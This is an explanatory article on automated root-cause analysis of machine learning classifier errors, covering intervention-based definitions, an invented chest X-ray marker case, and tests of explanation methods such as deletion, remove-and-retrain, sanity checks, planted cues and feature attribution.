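# Automated root-cause analysis of machine learning errors without human interpretation

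## What is the root cause of a model's error, and where does a person come in?

Automated root-cause analysis of machine learning errors uses software to find out why a trained model gave a wrong answer and to state the reason in a form that someone can act on. It belongs to the field of explainable artificial intelligence, but its aim is narrower because a diagnosis has to lead to a repair, while an explanation may only need to satisfy a curious user or a regulator.

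Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "dog" or "bird". Nobody writes its rules by hand. Developers collect training examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the function's parameters $\theta$ (in a neural network, often millions of numerical weights) to make the average loss, a measure of how far the outputs lie from the labels, as small as possible:

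$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

The developers then hope that the function also works on inputs outside the training set, and a misclassification is a case where it doesn't. The doctoral thesis *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) gives a more general condition that also covers numerical predictions. An error occurs when $\|f_\theta(x) - y\| \geq \tau$, where the user picks the tolerance $\tau$. For example, some buyers may accept a house-price prediction that is off by 10,000 dollars, while others may need a more accurate one.

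Nothing in the formula for training distinguishes a good reason from a bad one. Any pattern that lowers the average loss will do, including a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that goes with the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. The learned weights don't help much either, since a list of several million numbers tells a reader almost nothing. Researchers have therefore developed post-hoc explanations: accounts of a prediction computed after training, from a model not built to explain itself. Adebayo cites a count of about 46 such methods for images alone. The main families are these:

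- Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores drawn as colours over the pixels make a heatmap.
- A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input, so that a person can read the simple one instead. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods.
- Concept methods measure how strongly the output responds to a property with a human name, such as stripes or blur, located in the model's internal representation.
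- A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input or its representation that would change the prediction in a stated way.
- Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given prediction.

All of these produce raw material that a person has to interpret. When a heatmap shows a bright patch in one corner, for example, someone has to conclude from it that the model relies on a hospital's stamp. This is the interpretation step, and how much of it software can take over depends first on what counts as a correct diagnosis.

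### A definition by intervention

A root cause of a misclassification is a factor in the data, the model or the input whose correction would have prevented the error. Testing a factor means changing it while holding the rest fixed, then checking whether the error disappears. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) describes the underlying idea as finding out whether X caused Y by asking whether Y would still have happened without X. The test rules out factors that merely accompany the error. For example, if every misclassified photograph was taken on a Tuesday, but changing the date would not change the labels, the date is not the cause.

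Engineers who run large computer systems have a stricter definition of a root cause. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) defines it for cloud services, where a fault in one component spreads to others. The component must behave abnormally while the components that feed into it behave normally (the anomaly condition), and the failure must disappear once the component returns to its usual value (the fix condition).

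The fix condition applies directly to classifiers. The anomaly condition fits less well, because a classifier can make an error even when the image is ordinary, the training set was assembled in the usual way, and the code ran without a fault. In a cloud system, the anomaly condition stops the search by identifying where normal behaviour ends. Without it, several factors along the same causal chain can qualify as the root cause.

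Training usually involves random choices, which also complicates the definition. Two runs on the same data can produce different predictions for the same patient, so "the error would not have occurred" becomes a claim about probabilities. *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024) addresses this by defining a root cause as an intervention that makes failure more likely. The equivalent test for a suspected defect in the training data is to retrain several times with and without the defect and compare how often the error occurs.

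### Where a defect can lie

To test which explanation methods expose which defects, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts defects by their place in the pipeline.

Defects in the training data affect the inputs, the labels or both. One example is a set of photographs in which every bird appears against a blue sky, so a model can learn to call blue sky a bird. A few photographs may be enough to cause this kind of error. Adebayo's thesis mentions a face-recognition model that associated pink backgrounds with Tony Blair because a single training picture of him had a pink background. Wrong labels are also common. The thesis cites a check of a thousand examples from a Google emotion dataset, which found that about 30 per cent were labelled wrongly.

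A defect in the model lies in its parameters. For example, a programming mistake might reset some of the weights to their random starting values after training, and the model would then predict badly even though the data are fine.

An error can also come from the test input. A model trained on one kind of image may receive another kind, or the software that prepares images for the deployed model may scale them differently from the software used in training.

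All these errors appear at prediction, even when the defect that caused them is years old and sits in a spreadsheet of labels. Adebayo and colleagues also concede that their scheme may not neatly capture errors that come from a combination of factors, and such combinations are easy to construct.

### An invented case: the letter in the corner

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to recognise pneumonia from 10,000 chest X-rays. A portable scanner on a ward for severe respiratory illness produced 2,000 of them, and it stamps a "P" in the corner of each image. All 2,000 patients had pneumonia. The other 8,000 images come from an outpatient scanner that stamps nothing, and 800 of those patients had pneumonia. When the outpatient scanner breaks down, a healthy patient has her X-ray taken on the ward, and the classifier returns "pneumonia".

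One correct answer is that the "P" marker caused the error, because the model classifies the same image as healthy when the marker is painted out. The corresponding fix is to crop or paint over that corner of every image, which takes little work and could be done the same day.

Blaming the biased training set is just as correct. The illness rate was 100 per cent among marked images and 10 per cent among the rest, so the marker was an excellent predictor of illness. If the hospital had left out the ward's images, the marker would have carried no information. That fix requires retraining and discards the images of 2,000 of the 2,800 ill patients, probably the most severe cases.

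Alternatively, the cause was that the training set contained no healthy patients with a "P". If it had contained some, the model could not have kept its loss low by relying on the marker alone. The repair is to collect such counterexamples. A few hundred would weaken the shortcut, but it would take 18,000 to bring the illness rate on the ward scanner down to 10 per cent.

Each answer passes the intervention test, and they are compatible because they describe the same failure at the level of the image, the dataset's composition and the way the hospital gathered its data. But the fixes they suggest protect against different things. Painting out the "P" removes only that mark and leaves any other traces of the ward scanner. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a real case of this, in which networks were trained to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia.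 Cropping the images to the lungs removed several known giveaways, but the networks still picked up cues specific to the source of the data. The paper offers only hypotheses about what those cues were, such as whether patients stood or lay down, or the signature of an X-ray machine reserved for a COVID-19 ward.

The dataset-level answer also has a real example, which included an intervention. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai and in 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could identify the hospital system for 99.95 per cent of the NIH images and 99.98 per cent of the Mount Sinai ones. Ranking patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of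 0.861 on the combined data. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Zech and colleagues then built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospital systems, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When both systems had the same pneumonia rate, the model did about as well on images from a third system, in Indiana, as on new images from the first two. When the rates differed tenfold, it did better on the first two, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the imbalance, which they could correct, was a root cause of the gap. It does not show which marks in the images allowed the model to identify the hospital. In some images, heatmaps highlighted the letters that show left and right, but Zech and colleagues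 say they could not fully assess the other factors.

### Detecting, locating and explaining

Detecting an error means showing that the output was wrong, which requires little more than the true label. Locating it means finding the pixels, training examples or weights involved. Explaining it means showing that a change there would have prevented it. In the invented case, a radiologist detects the error by disagreeing with the output, a bright corner in a heatmap locates it, and painting out the "P" explains it.

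The location of a problem in a model is easily mistaken for its explanation. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and contain many small components, called attention heads, that each weight some patches more than others. Among 144 heads, they found one that, on 123 of 200 chest X-rays, concentrated on the top left corner, where hospitals stamp text, at the expense of the lungs. When they painted over the corner with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in those images and did not change in the others. These findings carefully locate the problem but do not yet explain it.

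They then switched the head off in a classifier trained to diagnose chest disease. Ten of the 200 predictions changed, at nearly the same rate for images where the head had favoured the corner (4.9 per cent) as for the rest (5.2 per cent). Switching off three suspect heads together changed 10 per cent of predictions, again with no particular effect on the affected images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the text signal redundantly, in more heads than they found. The results fit that explanation, but they fit equally well if the head's attention to corners has no bearing on the diagnosis. The painting experiment can't distinguish between the two because it measured attention, not diagnoses. They also first found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that its attention to corners did not develop for diagnosis.

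### The parts of the interpretation step

A person looking through heatmaps for the invented hospital notices that the corner keeps lighting up, recognises the bright spot as a scanner marker, judges that a diagnosis should not depend on it, and decides what to do. She usually doesn't separate these four steps, but software would need something different for each.

Noticing a pattern requires many explanations and a baseline, because a single heatmap can't show one. Muhumuza and Kalenzi automated this step by flagging an image when the head's average attention to the corner was more than twice its attention to the centre. A program can apply that rule to a million images, but the rule works because the researchers already knew that hospitals stamp text in corners. It would miss a tube across the chest. A more general method has to find regularities without a list of places to look. Software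 might find some regularities that people would miss, since *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points to evidence that networks exploit cues in medical images that are not obvious to a human viewer.

Naming requires a vocabulary and a way to check that the word fits. Muhumuza and Kalenzi call their head an annotation reader in one place and a detector of corner contrast in another. Their data suggest contrast, because the head also responded to a plain grey patch in place of the text. The two names imply different failures. A name is also of little use until software can sort other images by it. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to train a separate detector for chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, because one of its two collections of X-rays had no drain labels. It trained the detector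 on a small labelled subset and discarded every image on which the detector was unsure.

Deciding that a pattern is illegitimate is harder to automate. Adebayo gives two definitions of a spurious signal. Under the first, it is a feature that an expert in the field considers unrelated to the task, so an expert still has to make the judgment. Under the second, a signal is spurious if its correlation with the label differs between two settings by more than a chosen tolerance. For example, a hospital tag whose correlation with pneumonia is 0.8 in one hospital and 0 in another is spurious under any tolerance below 0.8. A program can check this, but it needs data from a second hospital and a person to set the tolerance. It will not flag a marker that both hospitals use in the same way, and it may flag a real symptom that is more informative in one population than in another. Adebayo says that the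 definition is no panacea.

Whether a model's reliance on a feature is an error can depend on what the model is for. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with a chest drain and 0.770 on images without one. That is a serious defect in a tool meant to find untreated patients, who don't have a drain yet. If the tool is used to count past cases in an archive, the drain is good evidence. The images and the network are the same in both uses, so analyzing them alone can't determine whether relying on the drain is an error.

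Choosing a repair requires a list of possible changes, a trial of each, and a way to weigh the results. The trials are the easiest part to automate. A program can retrain the model under each change and measure its errors on data from the place where the model will work, much as Zech and colleagues did with their artificial training sets. Trials are necessary because plausible repairs can fail. After Muhumuza and Kalenzi retrained their whole network on chest X-rays, the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 affected images. Weighing the results requires figures that are in neither the model nor the data, such as what 18,000 more X-rays of healthy people would cost, or how many missed cases of pneumonia the hospital would accept in exchange for fewer false alarms.

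## How can an explanation be validated without asking a person?

Software that chooses a repair based on an explanation needs a way to check that the explanation is true. People usually check a heatmap by looking at it, which is unreliable. Suppose a model has learned to label images with blue sky as birds, and two methods explain one of its correct predictions. One heatmap highlights the bird, and the other highlights only the sky. Most viewers would trust the first, but the second is correct because the model's prediction depends on the sky.

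An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it fits what a person expects. The map of the sky is faithful, while the map of the bird is only plausible. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that when a heatmap looks wrong, a viewer can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. A heatmap that looks right is no more reliable, since a faulty method may outline the most prominent object whatever the model does. A faithful heatmap may also look messy, such as a scatter of specks across the plumage, because training doesn't require a network to use whole objects.

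Researchers often automate the visual check by measuring how much a heatmap overlaps a person's outline of the object. This repeats the mistake, since the false map of the bird would score higher than the true map of the sky. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the reason: the correct explanation depends on what the network has learned, which nobody knows in advance.

Explanations need to be checked because explanation methods often contradict each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

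Dembinsky and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2025 for metrics, formulas that score the quality of an explanation, that don't need human judges. They found 362 publications that proposed at least one, and sorted more than 400 metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen groups measure faithfulness directly. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a known or annotated answer, and another 75 publications propose metrics that remove features in order of their supposed importance. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation, and the review doesn't test them against each other.

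### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test removes features one after another, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records how fast the model's score falls. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the features in the same order. If the ranking is good, the score should rise fast.

Suppose the invented hospital's classifier uses only three features of an X-ray. The marker $m$ is 1 if there is a "P" in the corner and 0 otherwise. The shadow $s$ is 1 if the lung looks hazy and 0 otherwise. The brightness $b$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 in every training image. The classifier computes

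$$f(m,s,b) = 5m + 3s + b$$

and returns "pneumonia" when the result is above 5. The healthy patient on the ward happens to have a harmless shadow, so all three of her features equal 1 and her score is 9.

One explanation ranks the marker first, then the shadow, then the brightness. Setting the features to zero in that order gives scores of 9, 4, 1 and 0, which average 3.5. A second explanation reverses the ranking, which gives scores of 9, 8, 5 and 0 and an average of 5.5. A lower average means the score falls faster, so the first explanation, which is correct, does better. It also does better on the insertion test, where a higher average is better, with 5.5 against 3.5.

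The trouble starts when deletion creates an input unlike any training data. Zero is an ordinary value for the marker, since the outpatient images don't have one, but no scanner produces an image with zero brightness. Training puts no constraint on what the function does there, so the network might just as well have learned

$$g(m,s,b) = 5m + 3s + b - 12\max(0,\; 0.5 - b)$$

The extra term is zero whenever the brightness is at least 0.5, so $f$ and $g$ agree on every image the hospital will take. At zero brightness, the term subtracts 6. The correct ranking now produces 9, 4, 1 and −6, an average of 2, while the reversed ranking produces 9, 2, −1 and −6, an average of 1. The reversed ranking therefore wins this test despite being wrong, and it also wins the insertion test by 2 to 1. Blacking out the image also lowers the patient's score to 2, which "corrects" the misdiagnosis and makes brightness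 look like its cause.

Filling in a typical value instead of zero solves the problem in this example. If deletion sets the brightness to 0.9, both functions fall only from 9 to 8.9, and the correct ranking again gets the best score. A typical value is harder to define in a real image, because a grey square in the middle of a lung is also unlike the training data.

In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) found this distortion in networks that label land use in aerial and satellite images. When they blacked out a rectangle of farmland, the network's score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. The score was still 0.38 when most of the image was black.

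Deletion tests can also mislead when features are redundant, as in images of farmland. Removing the 10 per cent of pixels that a heatmap ranked highest left the score at 0.98, and removing half the pixels left it at 0.64, because the remaining fields carried the same information. A deletion test can therefore rate a faithful heatmap of a large field below an equally faithful one of a small building.

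Deletion tests mainly measure faithfulness to a single prediction. They also give evidence about the cause of an error when one realistic deletion corrects it, as painting out the marker does for the healthy patient. But the usual score averages over the sequence of deletions and doesn't record whether any of them corrected the predicted label. It also doesn't explain why the model came to rely on the marker.

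### Removing features and retraining

A model may fail on altered images only because it has never seen any. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) proposes training on altered images to address this, a method it calls ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The procedure ranks the pixels of every image by their estimated importance, replaces a percentage of them, such as the top 10 per cent, with a constant value, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. It then repeats this for larger percentages. If accuracy falls when only a small percentage has been replaced, the ranking has found pixels that matter. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting to average out the randomness of training.

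This takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each, which required training 120 networks. That was feasible for the study on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, but not on the much larger ImageNet.

Retraining also means that the test measures how much information about the label is left in the data, rather than what the model that made the error relied on. Suppose the ward scanner leaves a slight grain in its images as well as the "P", and the hospital removes the "P" from every image and retrains. The new network can learn the grain instead and be just as accurate, so the "P" would appear unimportant even though the original network relied on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when several features are completely redundant, accuracy might not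 fall until all of them are removed.

The results also depend on how smooth the heatmap is. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), three well-known methods (DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) could remove up to 70 per cent of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images before accuracy fell. Redundancy alone can't explain that, since other methods lowered accuracy sooner. Two of those other methods slightly outperformed the paper's own, and the paper suggests this may be because they draw smoother maps. When its own maps were smoothed, the performance became similar. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps. Blurring a map adds no information about the model, so a small lead on this test is weak evidence of a better explanation.

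### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a less demanding test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). It replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and computes the heatmap again. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend on anything the model learned, so it can't reveal a defect the model picked up in training. A related test trains a model on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

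Failing the test can disqualify a method as a diagnostic tool, but passing it shows very little and can't confirm that any particular diagnosis is right. A method that reversed every correct ranking would be just as sensitive to the weights as one that left the rankings alone.

Turning the comparison into a number creates another problem. Klotz and colleagues used a score that measures how much the entropy of the map's values (roughly, how evenly they spread over their range) increases when the weights become random. If a bright spot moved from the corner to the lung, the entropy would stay the same, so the score would miss a complete change of explanation. They also scored maps of random noise, which have no connection to any model. On all three of their datasets, LIME, the surrogate method, scored no higher than the noise.

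### When the metrics disagree

An automatic system could use these metrics to pick the best explanation method for a given model, but only if the metrics agree. However, Tomsett and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020) that common metrics could be statistically unreliable and inconsistent with one another.

More recently, Klotz and colleagues applied ten metrics to five explanation methods. Two of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, but they ranked the methods differently. One correlates the importance of the removed pixels with the fall in the model's score, and the other removes whole segments of the image and tracks the fall in score. Averaged over the three datasets, Occlusion, which slides a blank square over the image and records how the score changes, came first on the correlation metric. GradCAM and DeepLIFT, which both work backwards through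 the network from its output, came first on the segment metric. On the largest dataset, Occlusion came last of the five on the segment metric, just ahead of random noise (0.48 against 0.44).

They then tested the metrics by adding noise to the images or to the networks' weights. A good metric should barely change when the noise is too weak to alter the predicted label, and should change clearly when the noise is strong enough to do so. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the two faithfulness metrics scored 0.56 and 0.60. The choice of filler affected the score, as the three-feature example would suggest. On the largest dataset, the segment metric scored 0.64 with the mean value as filler and 0.61 with black. Removing the least important segments first, with the mean as filler, raised the score to 0.75.

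Robustness metrics, which measure how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, scored highest, but they don't establish that an explanation is valid. One of them scored 0.68, among the best of the ten, yet it rated random noise above every real method on two of the three datasets, because noise is very stable on average. A system that used this metric to select a method on those two datasets would choose noise, which contains no information about the model.

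### Planting a cause

Planting the cause of an error avoids some of this circularity, because the experimenter then knows what the explanation should find. In a typical example, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) pastes pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographs and adds a cue, which can be a coloured patch, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole image. The cue matches the type of clothing in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the images, compared with 10 per cent by chance. One set of test images keeps that correlation and another assigns the cue at random. If the model does much worse on the random set, it has been relying on the cue.

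That comparison is essential because planting a cue in the data doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) describes language models trained on synthetic problems that contained a statistical artefact. A classifier could detect the artefact, but the trained models showed no measurable reliance on it, so an explanation that cited the artefact as a cause would have been wrong.

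*Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block, with one colour per class, to a share of the training images that ranges from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. It trains a separate classifier at each of the eleven rates and uses the classifiers' accuracy to estimate how much each one relies on the block. Valid explanations should change with that reliance. This is a stricter test than finding one obvious cue, and TCAV, an established concept method, showed no significant relationship between its explanations and the estimated reliance.

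The test also needs a control model, trained on images that contain the same cue but where the cue doesn't help predict the label. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of their dog photographs and 20 per cent of their cat photographs. For the control, they put it on half of each. The AUC of the model trained on the uneven set fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on the evenly marked images, which shows that it relied on the watermark. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark almost as strongly for the control as for this model, so without the control they would have seemed to identify the planted cause successfully.

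Planting a known cause of error directly tests whether a method can find causes, provided that the experimenter has confirmed that the model relies on the planted feature. However, people choose what to plant, so a method that finds coloured squares may still miss the grain in images from a particular scanner.

Some benchmarks have a known answer without a planted defect. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, start from artificial birds made of six parts, such as beaks and wings. The true importance of a part is the change in the model's output when the part disappears:

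$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here $x \setminus S_j$ is the image without part $j$. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't create an input unlike the training data. They extended the approach to silhouettes, time series made from the birds' outlines, and tables of numbers, and tested nine explanation methods.

No method did well throughout, and even with the true importances known, the ranking on the silhouettes depended on the measure of agreement. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had the highest similarity to the true importances, at 0.38 out of a possible 1, and LIME had the lowest, at 0.29. By AUC, which here measures how well a map separates relevant pixels from irrelevant ones, LIME was the best at 0.93 and integrated gradients was close to guessing at 0.51. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute LIME's mixed results to the way it cuts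 the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background but doesn't identify the right part of the bird.

On the tables, the plain gradient (the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes) reached a similarity of 0.98, the most impressive result in the benchmark. This result needs some caution because the benchmark defines true importance there as the change in output when a feature falls by one hundredth of its range, which is very nearly the gradient itself. A different definition, such as the effect of setting the feature to its average, could have favoured a different method.

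This kind of benchmark tests faithfulness, and its answers don't identify which influences on the model are defects. It could still be useful for automation. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which introduces another benchmark for tables and an explanation method that does well on it, suggests that software could use the known answers to select or tune explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues warn of circularity when a method optimises the metric later used to evaluate it, and the same risk would apply here.

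### Turning an explanation into a prediction

The tests so far apply mostly to scores and maps, but a diagnosis usually has to be stated in words. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) treat such a statement as a scientific hypothesis. If it correctly describes what a model does, someone who has only the statement and a new image should be able to predict the model's output.

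Schirris and colleagues studied a model that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer in small patches of microscope images. Based on earlier analyses, they wrote a detailed explanation in which aggressive tumour tissue and invasion of the surrounding fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. They then used GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model, in place of a human reader. It first described a patch in words, then used that description and the explanation to predict whether the risk model's score would be high, medium-high, medium-low or low. They merged these predictions into high and low and compared them with the real scores on 132 patches, and then on the subsets where the risk model's output was further from its decision boundary.

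They tested three other explanations for comparison. The first was a coarse one, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it. The second was the reverse of the first, and the third was a nonsensical one that attributed high scores to camels and low scores to cows. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Explanation | All 132 patches | 81 clearer patches | 29 most extreme patches |
|---|---|---|---|
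| Cows and camels | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Coarse, reversed | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Coarse | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Detailed | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Both controls gave the expected results. The nonsensical explanation scored about 0.5, and reversing the coarse explanation reversed the predictions, so GPT-4o's risk predictions were based on the explanation rather than on its own medical knowledge. But the test could not distinguish the detailed explanation from the coarse one, because their scores differed by only 0.02 and the uncertainty with 29 extreme patches is around 0.1.

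The automatic test also missed errors that a simpler experiment had found. Schirris and colleagues had moved a window across the tissue by hand, so that it gradually took in one new feature, and watched the risk score. The score rose when the window took in fat cells among the tumour cells, as the detailed explanation predicted. But it also rose for healthy glands and, in at least one place, for immune cells, which contradicts the explanation. The same explanation then got the highest AUC in the automatic test.

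A low AUC would be ambiguous as well, since GPT-4o might have misread the tissue. Schirris and colleagues expected better models to reduce that problem, and much stronger ones exist now. Even with a stronger model in place of GPT-4o, the test has a more basic limitation, because an explanation can predict a model's output without naming what drives it. If aggressive tumours usually came with a darker stain and the model responded only to the stain, an explanation that cited aggressive tumours would still predict well. The prediction test therefore measures how well an explanation matches the pattern of outputs. The moving window comes closer to testing a cause, although each move also pushes some tissue out of view.

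### Repairing the diagnosed cause

The most direct test of a diagnosis is to repair the supposed cause and check whether the error goes away. Schirris and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that is meant to distinguish cows from camels but instead distinguishes meadows from deserts. If that explanation of its errors is right, a model trained on a new set with cows in deserts and camels in meadows should stop making them.

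A fair version of this test needs a sham repair for comparison, because retraining alone changes some predictions. Suppose the invented hospital trains ten new networks on the original images, and nine misdiagnose the healthy patient. It trains ten more on images with the marker painted out, and two misdiagnose her. It trains another ten on images with an equally large patch painted over somewhere else, and eight misdiagnose her. The drop from nine to two is good evidence that the marker is a cause of the error, since the sham repair only reduced the count to eight. The hospital should also check other healthy patients from the ward, because a repair might correct one image by luck.

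This test applies the definition of a root cause directly, but it can mislead because a repair often changes several things at once. If the hospital added X-rays of healthy patients from the ward scanner, the errors might disappear. But the new images would have both the marker and the grain, so the result would support either diagnosis equally well. Zech and colleagues' artificial training sets had the same limitation.

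A correct explanation can also fail the retraining test. If the hospital paints out the marker and the retrained networks switch to the grain, the patient still gets the wrong diagnosis. Painting out the marker without retraining would show that the original network had relied on it, because that network's prediction would change to "healthy". Software would reject the marker as a cause if it ran only the retraining test, and would recommend a repair that doesn't work if it ran only the test on the original network.

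## Do feature attributions show why a model erred?

Before anyone can repair a supposed cause, something has to suggest one, and a feature attribution is a common first step. The simplest kind, the gradient map, measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each part of the input. If $F_k(x)$ is the network's score for class $k$, the map gives pixel $i$ the value

$$E_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial F_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

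For the invented hospital's classifier, $f(m,s,b) = 5m + 3s + b$, the gradients are 5 for the marker, 3 for the shadow and 1 for the brightness, which is the correct ranking. Now suppose the software caps the score at 6. The diagnoses stay the same, because any score above 5 counts as pneumonia. But the healthy patient's uncapped score is 9, so a tiny change in any feature no longer affects the output, and all three gradients are zero, as if nothing in the image mattered.

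Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, often a black image, to the real one:

$$E_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_k\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

If the baseline is zero for all three features, the capped score rises over the first two-thirds of the path and then stays flat. Integrated gradients therefore assigns 3.33 to the marker, 2 to the shadow and 0.67 to the brightness. These values always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, which is 6 here, so the choice of baseline matters. The function $g$ from the deletion example differs from $f$ only on very dark images. A path that starts from black passes through them, so for $g$ integrated gradients assigns 7 to brightness and 5 to the marker. If the baseline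 brightness is 0.9 instead, brightness gets 0.1.

LIME and SHAP use no gradients, so they work with any model that returns an output. LIME cuts an image into segments, switches off random combinations of them, records the output each time and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, in which each segment's weight is its score. SHAP is similar but chooses its weights to approximate Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Both methods depend on what replaces a segment that is switched off, so they can have the same problem with unnatural images.

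All of these methods explain an output, but an error is a mismatch between the output and the truth. Suppose a second patient on the ward does have pneumonia, and her X-ray has the same marker, shadow and brightness as the healthy patient's. The classifier is right about her and wrong about the healthy patient, but the attributions are identical because the inputs are. They can highlight the marker in both cases, but someone still has to know that the marker shouldn't count as evidence.

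### Four planted defects

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted four defects and checked whether 15 attribution methods exposed them. For the two defects in the training data, they used 5,000 photographs of dogs and 5,000 of birds. A small network trained on the unaltered photographs classified 94 per cent of test images correctly.

To create a spurious correlation, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained the network again. They confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds by testing it on skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them. It labelled the skies as birds and the forests as dogs 97 per cent of the time.

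They then compared the heatmaps with two versions of the right answer using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical. The first version was a mask that gave all the importance to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. This mask is a harsh standard because it spreads importance over the entire background, while the network may use only a few patches of sky. The two lowest scores came from VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, and from a method that squares its values. Both tend to produce a mostly empty map with a few bright spots, which could correctly show what the network used and still look nothing like the mask.

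The second version weighted the first mask by the method's own heatmap for the same background without the animal. With this version, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad rose from 0.075 to the top score. Adebayo and colleagues take the results as evidence that attributions can identify a spurious background. That seems right, since a faithful method's map for this network should barely change when the animal is removed. But a method that highlighted textured backgrounds for every network could also score well, and the comparison included no network that ignored the background.

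The methods were much worse at revealing wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images, which lowered test accuracy to 88 per cent. They then compared each mislabelled image's heatmap with the one from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the heatmaps gave almost no sign that the labels were wrong.

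Some of this follows from how the methods work. A wrong label has no location in the picture, and a network has to use the dog's pixels whether it has learned to label the image "dog" or "bird". In a two-class problem, evidence for "bird" is also evidence against "dog", and the gradient map drops the sign that would separate them. The network may also have classified many of the mislabelled images correctly, in which case their maps would not be expected to change. It matched about 93 per cent of its training labels, and it would have matched 90 per cent by predicting the true class every time.

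The third defect was an accidental reset of a network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues simulated it with the randomisation test, replacing the weights of VGG-16, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed when the upper layers were random. These methods pass scores back from the output to the pixels and combine mainly positive contributions on the way. Multiplying many matrices of positive numbers tends to produce a matrix that maps every input to nearly the same pattern, so the upper layers no longer affect the heatmap. A reset is also easy to detect without an explanation method, because the network's accuracy collapses.

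To test the last defect, the wrong kind of input, they showed small grey pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. They compared the heatmaps with those of a network trained on clothing. For integrated gradients, the visual similarity was between 0.67 and 0.70, but the rank correlation between the pixels' scores was almost exactly zero. A person would see the outline of a shirt in both maps and might conclude that both networks recognised it. Software could detect the difference from the ranks, but only by comparison with a correctly trained network, and a team that already had one would use that network instead.

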